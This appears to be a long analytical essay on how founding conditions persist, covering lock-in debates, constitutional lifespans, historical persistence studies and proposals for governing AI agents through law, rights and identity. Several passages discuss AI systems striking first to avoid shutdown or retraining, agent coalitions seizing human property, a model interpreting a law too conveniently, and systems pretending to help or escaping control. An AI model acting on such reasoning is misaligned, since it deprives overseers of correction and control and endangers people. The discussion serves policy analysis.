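If nobody dominates, strong defences could have a similar effect. Suppose three groups hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the world's resources, and an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win. The largest group can't conquer even the smallest alone, since that would take 60 percent, but the two largest groups together can. If an attacker needs five times the defender's resources, even that alliance fails. All three groups can then keep what they have, even if they are slow, cautious or generous.

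Defenders never kept such an advantage for long. New weapons overcame both castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks that defenders of star systems might keep theirs. If settlers could keep the systems they reached first, whoever was strongest at the time of the division would gain most, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. Sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so the division could begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress.

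Strong defences would therefore intensify competition before the division. A group that spent ten years checking its probes' values could find that others had already taken the nearest stars. Secure territory also doesn't guarantee stable values, because a group might keep its territory for a million years and change its mind many times.

MacAskill describes a world government that can keep itself in power for ten years. In that time it develops the means to stay for another 20, and in those 20 the means to stay for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it implies that the decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

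Whether this works depends on how quickly the regime's risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, the regime has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

Because of all these possibilities, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If a future worth 100 and a future worth 0 are equally likely, the variance is 2,500. If events then make one of them 80 percent likely, the variance falls to 1,600, a drop of 36 percent. A reduction of a third therefore leaves a great deal undecided. The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement rather than the result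 of a model.

### Hanson and Karnofsky on competition

Hanson accepts that AI systems could live forever but doubts that this would make their values permanent. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, and their values still change. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing what it does, and it stops working well as everything around it changes. Immortality also doesn't lead to a takeover, since immortal beings can compete. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* concludes that MacAskill's scenario needs one power to suddenly gain an enormous lead, which Hanson considers unlikely.

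Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had already debated the subject with Hanson. Karnofsky had written that advanced technology might make societies stable for billions of years, and Hanson objected that competition between them would keep causing change. In his reply, *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky separated competition from the other things that have stopped rulers from keeping a society unchanged. He argued that technology could largely eliminate death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor, but that a ruler with perfect control at home could still face an attack from outside.

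Karnofsky thought this threat might end in three ways. The first developer of AI that automates research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and then take control. The major powers could divide the galaxy and agree not to attack one another. Or settlements in space could turn out to be easy to defend.

If competition continues, its results may still be predictable. Karnofsky reads Hanson as expecting a world full of beings that work almost all the time just to survive. Starting values would matter little in that world, even though no ruler had fixed anything in place. A third possibility is a society that deliberately protects diversity and stays open to change.

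Karnofsky also notes that an open society can choose lock-in at any later time, while a society that chooses it even briefly may never be able to reverse the decision. If an open society has a 0.1 percent chance of choosing lock-in each year, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 years.

The asymmetry disappears if locked-in societies also break down. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of breaking down and becoming open again, only about 9 percent of societies would be locked in at any given time in the long run. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether a society without outside rivals decays.

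Hanson suspects that a world government might deteriorate because it would have no competitors to learn from or lose to. *Will World Government Rot?* compares this to the rise and fall of empires, and to the nuclear industry, where strict regulation raised costs and greatly limited what the technology achieved. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits to having overlooked a worse case, a competent world government with bad values. Such a government might adopt futarchy, Hanson's proposal for choosing policies by betting on which ones will best achieve agreed goals. If those goals required civilisation to last, futarchy might prevent the decay that would otherwise bring the government down.

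Evidence from past empires is only partly relevant, because none of them could store a perfect copy of its founders' judgement. But stored copies cannot prevent every kind of decay, since a government can remain loyal to its original goals while becoming steadily worse at achieving them.

Hanson also criticises MacAskill's remedy. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill hopes for a long period of reflection before anyone makes irreversible choices, and considers rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He recognises the paradox that some institutions must become permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in. Hanson thinks a central power able to enforce those rules is one of the most likely causes of lock-in.

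### Setting up such arrangements among rivals

Somebody has to build these arrangements while competition is still going on, before they can suspend it. Suppose a country adopts an AI-enforced constitution that bans some profitable uses of AI, and this slows its growth enough that its resources fall by 1 percent per period relative to a rival's. If it starts with five times the rival's resources, it keeps its lead for about 160 periods. That is 160 years if a period is a year, but little more than 13 years if a period is a month.

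A leading country may therefore have time to bring others into an agreement, even if it accepts some disadvantage. A country without a lead would fall behind at once if it did the same, so it might choose a constitution that bans nothing profitable.

A treaty avoids this problem if all the main competitors join at once, since each accepts the same restriction. But any competitor that stays outside gains on the members, and so does a member that cheats undetected. The parties need reliable verification before they can safely slow down, and they may have to develop it when speed matters most.

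Within a successful regime, government departments, officials and AI systems would still compete for budgets and computing power, and those that bent the constitution in their own favour might grow at the expense of the rest. The regime could check for such changes against its stored original, but it would have to allow some rivalry to find out which departments did their work badly.

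## How long human institutions have lasted

Countries have written hundreds of constitutions, all for people rather than AI systems to enforce, and most did not last long. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to list every national constitution since 1789 and found 792. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and about 7 percent lasted less than two years.

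The same researchers later raised their estimate to 19 years in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years, so that the dead would not govern the living.

Constitutions become slightly less likely to end as they age. In the 2007 study, half had ended by age 18, but 19 percent reached age 50. If the yearly risk had been constant, about 15 percent would have. Even very old constitutions can end, as when Sweden replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974.

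The lifespans of constitutions also vary by region, from an average of 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (Brian Christopher Jones, 2025) finds that many Western countries have almost stopped writing new constitutions. France's 13 constitutions before 1945 lasted an average of 12 years, and its two since then have averaged almost 40. Elkins and colleagues had found the opposite trend worldwide, with lifespans falling from 21 years before the end of the First World War to 12 afterwards. Both findings can be right, because Jones left out Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe.

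Judging only by today's constitutions makes constitutions seem to last much longer than they do, because most of the short-lived ones are gone. According to Jones, the 95 constitutions of Western Europe, the United States and Canada have lasted 43 years on average, but the ones now in force are on average 105 years old. Arguments that rest on famous survivors, such as the US Constitution or the Catholic Church, have the same problem.

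### Survival by changing

Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants to do something it forbids. The leader can give up, amend the constitution, persuade a court to reinterpret it, or get rid of it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void. In the 1990s another Brazilian president wanted a second term, but by then Brazil's constitution was fairly easy to amend, so it survived with the term limit removed.

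Their statistical model suggests that this flexibility greatly helps constitutions last. A constitution that is easier than average to amend has a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that is harder than average. The yearly risk of ending is about 0.7 percent for the first and 4 percent for the second. The model controls for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions, but countries that agree to flexible rules may also be more stable in ways it doesn't measure.

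The US Constitution is a conspicuous exception. In The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton note that it was adopted by a small group that ignored its mandate, isn't very detailed and is exceedingly hard to change. They prefer Norway's, which has lasted since 1814 and is easy to amend. Norway's foreign ministry funded the programme that published their paper. The Local also reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, although many of the rest were adopted less than 100 years ago.

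Luck alone can hardly explain why the US Constitution has lasted 225 years. If constitutions faced a constant risk of ending and lasted 19 years on average, the chance of one lasting that long would be about 1 in 140,000. Something lowered the risk, but it may have been the country's wealth and security as much as anything the framers wrote. The Constitution's survival could also be an example of what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity.

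Flexibility has a drawback for someone who wants a founding rule to last, because amendments can change the rule. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between the text before and after a year with amendments, compared with 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. If each year's amendments were unrelated to the last, about 31 years with amendments would change a constitution as much as replacing it. The 0.53 may exaggerate how much a new constitution inherits from the old one, since constitutions everywhere have a lot in common.

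The way a country is governed can also outlast its constitutions. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 of them after 1844 and stayed authoritarian through most. Chile, by contrast, became a democracy under a heavily amended version of the constitution that the dictator Augusto Pinochet had commissioned. Counting constitutions therefore gives only a rough idea of how long a founder's influence lasts.

### Effects that may last for centuries

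Economists have looked for that influence directly by testing whether places that differed long ago still differ today. The best-known of these persistence studies, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001), argues that in colonies where Europeans could settle safely, such as New Zealand, they demanded the property rights and limits on government they had at home. In colonies where disease killed many of them, colonial powers tended to set up regimes designed to extract gold, crops or labour. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company, 1792–93, 72 percent of the European settlers died.

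A simple comparison of rich and poor countries can't show that good institutions cause wealth, because rich countries can also afford better institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues needed something that had influenced institutions but had no other effect on incomes today. They chose the death rates of early settlers, soldiers and bishops. Malaria and yellow fever caused most of these deaths, and both were much less dangerous to local adults, who had developed immunity.

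Acemoglu and colleagues found that settler mortality explained more than a quarter of the variation in present-day institutions across 64 former colonies. They measured institutions by how well each country protected investors from having their property seized. The quarter of colonies with the lowest settler mortality scored 7.9 out of 10, and the quarter with the highest scored 5.9. They estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold, at a time when Chile was about eleven times as rich.

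Beliefs may last as long as institutions do. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) matched records of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group with modern surveys. Members of the groups that lost the most people are less trusting today. States captured most of the early victims in raids and wars, but individuals later kidnapped or tricked neighbours and even relatives to sell them.

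Mistrustful groups might have sold more slaves to begin with. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used the distance between a group's ancestral home and the coast, which affected how many people the traders took, and controlled for how far from the coast each person lives now. They also looked at people who had moved away from their ancestors' region, who live under different local institutions but may have kept their family's attitudes. Most of the slave trade's effect depended on people's ancestry rather than on where they live now.

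*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2011) covers the longest span. During the Black Death of 1348–50, many German towns blamed their Jews for the plague and massacred them, while others did not. Voigtländer and Voth found that the towns with massacres were roughly six times as likely to see an attack on Jews in the 1920s, although such attacks were rare everywhere. These towns also voted more for the Nazi Party, deported a larger share of their Jews and sent more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

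Many of these towns had few or no Jews for centuries in between, so residents lost little by being hostile to them. Voigtländer and Voth found less persistence in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. A trading city that is hostile to outsiders loses business, and immigrants bring their own attitudes. If the results are sound, they closely resemble those of the maltose experiment, in which selection erased the founders' influence on fitness but left more of it on cell size.

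### Copied laws and first settlers

Many countries got their legal systems from whoever conquered or colonised them. English common law relies heavily on judges and their past decisions, while the civil law that Napoleon's armies spread across Europe relies more on written codes. In the late 1990s Rafael La Porta and colleagues found that common-law countries protected investors better and had more developed financial markets. They concluded that the origin of a country's law still affects its economy.

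This is a founder effect on a large scale, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the data of Acemoglu and colleagues, the conditions settlers found in a colony mattered but its legal origin did not. Elkins and colleagues found that common-law countries keep their constitutions no longer than other countries do. Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales noted in 2003 that France's stock market in 1913 was about twice as large as America's relative to the size of the economy. Legal origin didn't change during the twentieth century, so it can't by itself explain why the United States later overtook France on this measure.

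In 1973 the geographer Wilbur Zelinsky argued that the first group to establish a lasting society in a place has a decisive influence on its later culture, however small the group. He called this the doctrine of first effective settlement. In his view, a few hundred colonists could shape a place's culture more than tens of thousands of immigrants who arrived a few generations later.

The doctrine is hard to test because the word "effective" excludes any group whose society collapsed. A better test is whether later arrivals adopt the founders' ways even when they outnumber the founders' descendants. In the 1990 census, far more Americans reported German ancestry than English, yet most German-American families had long since switched to English. But language is a shared convention, so newcomers gain a lot by learning it. They gain less by changing their religion or cooking, and many immigrant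 groups in the United States kept both.

### Problems with the evidence

Critics of the colonial study first questioned its death rates. In a 2008 paper subtitled *An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data*, David Albouy showed that 36 of the 64 countries were assigned rates from other countries, often based on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The study also mixed rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, some of whom were on campaign, in a way that favoured its theory. Once Albouy corrected these problems, the link between mortality and property rights was no longer reliable.

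Acemoglu and colleagues replied in 2012 that Albouy had dropped almost 60 percent of their sample, including all of Latin America, despite good historical evidence about mortality in those places. They also showed that limiting the influence of the most extreme death rates made their result stronger. This is a fair answer to the charge that a few bad numbers produced the result. But the borrowed rates still aren't independent observations, and borrowing makes neighbouring countries look more alike than they were.

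Similarity between neighbours is a problem for nearly all persistence studies. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate it by simulating 250 towns scattered over a map. They gave each town two scores, one for the past and one for the present. The two sets of scores were unrelated, but in both sets nearby towns had similar scores. An ordinary statistical test that should find a false link about 5 percent of the time found one in 38 percent of the simulations, because it treated the towns as 250 separate pieces of evidence when many nearly duplicated their neighbours.

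Kelly made the same criticism of 27 studies in 2019. The newer paper re-examines 30 studies from leading journals. It removes broad geographical trends from the data, then treats the map as a few large regions, usually four, instead of hundreds of separate places. Only two of the 30 results stayed significant at the usual 5 percent level. The table gives p-values for four of the studies. A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were no link.

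| Study | Link tested | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Settler deaths and property rights | below 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Nunn and Wantchekon | Slave exports and trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| La Porta and colleagues | Common law and creditors' rights | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Voigtländer and Voth | Plague-era massacres and Nazi votes | 0.012 | 0.07 |

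The German result holds up best of the four. Towns a few miles apart often treated their Jewish residents differently, so a broad geographical trend can't easily explain it. In the colonial study, adding only indicators for world regions and distance from the equator raised the p-value to 0.25. Defenders of the theory could reasonably object that if Africa has weaker property rights because settlers died there, comparing African countries only with one another removes much of the difference the theory is supposed to explain. But without those controls, the evidence is essentially a comparison of a few continents, which differ in many other ways.

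A high p-value doesn't show that history had no effect. With only four regions, a link has to be much stronger than usual to count as significant, so the corrected test will miss many real effects. Conley and Kelly emphasise that they haven't disproved any of the studies. They write that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

They also split each map into three regions, and in 18 of 27 studies the relationship was reversed in at least one region. So even if founding events have lasting effects on average, someone planning a new institution can't assume the same effect in a particular place.

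Researchers also choose which links to test. If they tested 1,000 connections between medieval events and modern life, and none were real, about 50 would still be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, even if the test worked perfectly. Few journals would want to publish the other 950. The data on constitutional lifespans are more trustworthy in this respect because Elkins and colleagues also counted the constitutions that failed.

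### What keeps institutions in place

The people who benefit from an institution usually defend it, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this is why harsh colonial regimes survived independence. If forced labour brings in £1 million a year, 100 families who control the state get £10,000 each, while 10,000 families would get only £100 each and have less reason to fight for the system. Colonial powers had often left the daily running of the state to a small local elite, which then took over. In Guatemala, coffee growers relied on forced labour until the country became a democracy in 1945.

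Replacing an institution can also be more expensive than keeping it. Courts and limits on government are expensive to set up, so a new elite that inherits them may keep them, while one that inherits an extractive system may not pay to replace it. People also make investments that suit the existing rules. Someone who has bought land or started a factory will support spending on courts that protect property, just as trained typists supported QWERTY.

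Citizens' expectations of one another also protect constitutions. One person who resists a president's illegal order will probably fail and suffer for it, while a large group may succeed. A written rule helps because everyone can see when the president has broken it and can expect others to object. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer if the public has approved them in a vote or through an elected convention, but only in democracies. Citizens learn little from a dictator's referendum about what their neighbours would defend.

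Institutions also have to train newcomers. Law schools teach each generation to think in terms of the existing law, and parents pass on attitudes such as mistrust. Suppose everyone in a town follows a custom. Each year 2 percent of the residents are replaced, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen resident but fails to learn the custom one time in ten. After a century, 82 percent of residents still follow it. If 10 percent are replaced each year, with the same failure rate, only 37 percent do.

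### What ends them

Most constitutions that ended were not outcompeted by better ones. About half of all replacements came within three years of a major shift towards or away from democracy. Coups, defeat in war, internal unrest and a new constitution in a neighbouring country all made replacement more likely. *A Constitution I Am Used To* (2025) reports that 14 of 18 Latin American countries have adopted a new constitution since military rule ended in the region. Still, more than half of constitutions survived even severe shocks.

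Lifespans of 17 or 19 years therefore measure how often countries have political crises more than how strongly constitutions compete. States rarely disappear, and a state with mediocre institutions can last a long time if its neighbours leave it alone. The record may understate how long starting conditions would persist in a calm period, when few crises would occur, and overstate how long they would persist in a period when badly run competitors quickly lose their resources.

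Conquest can end one set of institutions and start another. Elkins and colleagues expected constitutions written under foreign occupation to be weaker, because the army that enforces them eventually leaves. American officials largely drafted Japan's constitution in 1946, and it is still in force and has never been amended. The occupation was short, but Japanese parties, courts and voters came to rely on the constitution and had their own reasons to keep it.

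Migration changes a population more slowly, as in the German cities where medieval hatreds faded. A population of AI agents could change much faster than any city, because a company can replace every copy of a model in a day. If the new agents are copies of the old ones, they follow the local customs from the start. If they come from a different lineage, no old agents are left for them to learn the customs from.

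## Law and institutions for AI agents

An AI agent from a new lineage may obey local law without having learned local customs, because it would lose more by breaking the law than it would gain. Suppose 1,000 agents trade under one system of courts. Each owns property worth 10 and earns 1 a year from trade. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that income is worth 20 today. An agent that seizes a neighbour's property gains 10, but the courts then stop enforcing its contracts, so nobody trades with it and it loses the income worth 20.

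An inherited law could outlast the values of the agents that first lived under it. If companies replace 10 percent of the agents each year, only about five of the original 1,000 remain after 50 years. But each replacement faces the same choice as the founders did. Because everyone else uses the courts, it gains by using them too, even if it doesn't value the law or come from a lineage that did.

The argument fails for agents with little to lose. An agent whose owner will retire it next month loses less than 0.1 in future trade by stealing 10. To deter theft, the loss has to fall on someone who will still be around, such as the owner. Courts also have to catch thieves often enough, because if they catch only 40 percent of thieves, a thief can expect to gain 10 and lose 8.

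Powerful agents might also take over the courts together. Suppose 600 agents declare the property of the other 400 forfeit and divide it, gaining about 6.7 each. If every agent trades equally with all the others, each of the 600 loses 40 percent of its future trade, a loss of 8, so the coalition does better to leave the rules alone. But if the 400 supplied only a tenth of the coalition's trade, each member would lose 2 and come out about 4.7 ahead.

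Members of the coalition would then have to worry that 400 of them would turn on the other 200 in a second seizure. After the first seizure, each member has about 16.7 in property and 18 in future trade. If the chance of losing all of it later is more than about 13 percent, joining was a mistake. The most vulnerable group is therefore one that owns a lot, adds little to trade and is easy to tell apart from everyone else, because taking its property need not alarm anyone else. Humans could eventually become such a group.

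### Shared law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson imagines having to leave home and choose another country. Most people would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy what they liked cheaply and keep their property safe. Few would check how its citizens answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks people should choose future robots the same way. While robots are about as capable as humans, the best ones are productive partners that settle disputes by law. Once robots far surpass humans, people will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire, with little work to offer and a strong interest in neighbours who respect property.

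The human pensioners' main protection is that the robots would apply the same law to people as to one another. This works if robots fear that seizing human property would put their own at risk. But they might make an exception for humans and still trust the law among themselves. For generations, American courts similarly enforced contracts between white citizens while treating enslaved people as property.

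One commenter on Hanson's post wrote that the shared law would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power. Another pointed out that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values as well. That is true, but outsiders can check whether an agent obeys the law much more easily than they can check what it values. For example, a court can find out whether an agent paid for its chips even if nobody can tell what the agent cares about.

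### Property and contracts for AI systems

Under current law, an AI system cannot own property or make contracts that a court would enforce. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems do both, and letting them sue people who harm them. The proposal concerns systems of roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with human ones. The company that owns such a system has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, which gives the system a reason to strike first.

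A simple game illustrates the problem. If people and AI systems leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if they had left each other alone.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile a remedy. People would still make the AI work for them, and would have to leave it a payoff of more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. They would also have to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold because a lone attack brings in 5,000 to divide, but they couldn't if it brought in only 3,999.

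Trade avoids this problem because it benefits both sides. In the same game, each exchange of goods or services gives each side 3, and the two can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. A contract that only banned attacks would be worthless, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But ordinary courts can handle small contracts for computing power or vaccines.

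The calculation does not discount later gains, which are usually worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein expect that discounting would only raise the number of trades required, but it can also mean that no number is enough. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, one trade a week forever is worth about 1,600 today, and one a day is worth about 11,000. Weekly trade would therefore not outweigh an attack even if it continued forever.

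People also need to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that did every job better than people might still hire them for some, as a busy lawyer hires an assistant. If chips were its scarcest resource, it might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it valued more. If energy were scarcest, people would be using energy it needed, and it would gain by taking the world's power supply and letting them starve.

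Even when trade is worth more than war, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to be dangerous. At that stage people could take everything the systems produce, so agreeing to share it would be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that people meant to cooperate.

### Rights and the loss of human influence

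The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said in a Guardian interview that giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake, because people would no longer be allowed to shut them down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes this remark. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. But they want an AI to be able to sue anyone who deliberately destroys it, so Bengio's objection applies to their proposal.

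Property rights could also reduce human influence without violence. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of the world's wealth and increase it by 10 percent a year, while people increase theirs by 3 percent. The AI systems would catch up in about 70 years, or in about 20 if their wealth grew by 30 percent a year. After that, they could afford more lawyers, lobbyists and security than people, and would be in a much better position to rewrite the law.

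Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems could use their rights to become so powerful that they no longer need peace with humans. They would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not buying weapons or political influence and not improving themselves without human oversight. An AI with property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it. If the arrangement failed, they expect that a frightening event would unite people behind withdrawing the rights.

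That last expectation is the weakest part of the proposal. Gradual enrichment may never produce a frightening event, and by the time people became worried, many would be working for AI systems or would have lent them money. The game also has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". In a competition among many AI lineages, property rights would favour those that reinvested the most.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

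Developers could also keep AI agents within the law by designing them to obey it, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons. An agent would have to obey the law but, unlike a company or other legal person, could not own property or go to court in its own name.

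*Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, says the agent should obey the law even if the person it works for doesn't want it to. This matters most in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that officials should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any public power. A president who wants to jail opponents illegally currently needs thousands of people to go along with it, and some may refuse. Agents that followed every order would remove that obstacle.

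Law-following agents don't obey out of fear of punishment, so they should behave well even where the law is rarely enforced. But they are also at the greatest disadvantage there, because customers who want to break the law will choose a different agent. An agent may also interpret a law too conveniently, as gpt-oss-20b did when it reasoned that a shiv was too small a weapon to count.

Agents that follow the law do little to preserve any particular law. If a legislature repeals a law, they stop following it, and if a faction takes over the legislature, they obey the faction's laws. But they could help preserve the procedure for making and changing laws, provided they recognise when someone has violated it.

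Law-following and AI rights are compatible. Rights would give courts a way to punish agents whose training failed to make them obedient. Salib co-wrote the overview of the field with O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

### Telling agents apart

Courts can't punish an agent they can't identify. In the example of the 1,000 traders, a thief loses 20 because everyone stops dealing with it. If returning under a new name costs it only 1, theft becomes profitable. People find it hard to change their identity, but an agent can copy itself and start again in seconds.

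In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and co-authors describe three tools for governing AI agents. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public. Certification provides assurance about how an agent behaves, and an agent ID holds information about a particular running copy of an agent.

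*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through a special kind of company, the "A-corp". The agent would sign its credentials with a secret cryptographic key, and a bank could check them much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. Browsers do this for every secure connection, so the technology already works at a very large scale. It is harder to decide who may issue the credentials and what happens when an agent misuses them.

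The European Union has begun to build a register of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the register records that a system exists and who provides it, but does not limit how the system behaves in use. Most agents probably fall outside the register. The same work recommends registering each agent together with the person responsible for it and the documents that define what it may do.

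### What governments are settling now

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A later legislature could repeal either law by an ordinary vote, and few businesses depend on them. Granting personhood would be much harder to undo, because AI systems would soon have property, employees and creditors. The bans don't stop an AI from running a company that people own.

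*AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. Courts can still apply older law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

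A rule that makes companies pay for their agents' mistakes gives them a reason to keep control of those agents. Legislatures can change liability rules as easily as personhood bans, but opposition to any change will probably grow as insurers price their policies around the rules and companies write them into contracts. Identification systems may become even harder to replace once banks and courts rely on them to check who they are dealing with, for the same reason that a widely used agent protocol is hard to replace.

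On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is still only a proposal, and a change of government could end it. A signed agreement would be harder to abandon, especially if countries had begun to inspect one another's AI systems.

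### Laws and customers as a source of selection

Courts also affect which agents leave the most copies. If fraud lets an agent leave 5 percent more copies per generation, courts have to remove more than about 4.8 percent of fraudulent agents in each generation to stop fraud from spreading. Enforcement can work even if a lineage's founders were dishonest. But it also favors fraudulent agents that are good at avoiding detection.

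In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao ask when people's responses favour AI that benefits them. In their model, each copy of an AI system either spends all its resources on replicating or gives up a fraction c of them to help people. Occasionally a failure, such as a shared software fault, hits every copy in a lineage at once. People then choose which copies to restore, giving priority to those that helped.

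Helping is therefore a kind of insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but a lineage that a single failure wipes out never recovers. If people reward helpful copies only by restoring them, the share of copies that help in the fastest-growing lineage is:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0, no copies help, and if it is above 1, they all do. The chance of a common failure in each generation is p, the accuracy with which people tell helpful copies from selfish ones is s, and the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of people's ability to repair it, is h. The second term accounts for people sometimes restoring selfish copies by mistake, and the third for a lineage needing less insurance if it can repair itself. The table gives results for a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent loss from helping.

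| Accuracy of human judgement | Self-repair relative to human repair | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |

The insurance is weak even under ideal conditions, and small imperfections remove it. Rewards in normal times work much better. If people judge with 90 percent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's usual output makes up for what the copy gives up by helping, and selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps. Customers already provide something similar when they pay for good service, though they pay for what benefits themselves rather than everyone.

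A lineage of AI systems gains no competitive advantage from benefits it provides to humanity as a whole. If an AI system improves public health, the healthier population can support every lineage, including those that contributed nothing. Lo and Zhao find that when people can't tell helpful copies from selfish ones, selection favours giving no help at all.

Success can also undermine an arrangement in which AI lineages earn human help. Once a lineage needs fewer resources to repair itself than to earn that help, selection switches abruptly to self-repair. A growing AI population can have a similar effect by spreading a fixed amount of human help over more copies. People may also leave the work of judging AI systems to others, since they benefit either way. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans, which is far too slow to matter here, but free riding could spread by imitation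 within a few years. Governments usually deal with such problems through taxes, and they could fund AI evaluation the same way.

Early luck can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, AI systems became helpful enough to sustain human growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs. The paper compares two runs. The one that ended well had five common failures in the first human generation, while the other had only one. The failures slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to build their ability to help, which made helping people more worthwhile.

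Punishing selfish systems can backfire. Suppose evaluators misjudge 10 percent of systems, and helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help by 15 percent and escaping human control by 20 percent. Helping is then the best strategy only if the penalty cuts the growth of systems judged selfish by between about 12 and 56 percent. If the penalty is smaller, systems grow fastest by being openly selfish and risking it. With a larger penalty, pretending to help leads to faster growth than helping, because evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never penalise those that pretend.

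If people stop controlling which AI systems may replicate, the share of helpful copies moves towards the level that people's remaining responses favour, regardless of the level the controls had established. If those responses favour no helping, and helping reduces a system's replication rate by 5 percent, the ratio of helpful to selfish copies falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao stress that their thresholds are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of most of the quantities.

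The change is much slower if people still favour helpful systems somewhat. In three simulated cases, at least 87 percent of behaviour was still helpful on average during the first human generation after controls ended, but the share then fell towards long-run levels of between 20 and 48 percent. Getting close to those levels typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations. That is at least 300 years if an AI generation lasts six months, but only about two to six years if it lasts a day.

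## Choosing which starting conditions to shape

People who want to influence how competition among AI systems begins have limited money and political support, so they may have to choose between, for example, making one model more honest and campaigning for a law that covers every model. They can compare such projects by multiplying three quantities: how much a project changes the starting conditions, how likely the change is to last, and how much good it does if it lasts. The result may be negative, because a lasting change can do harm.

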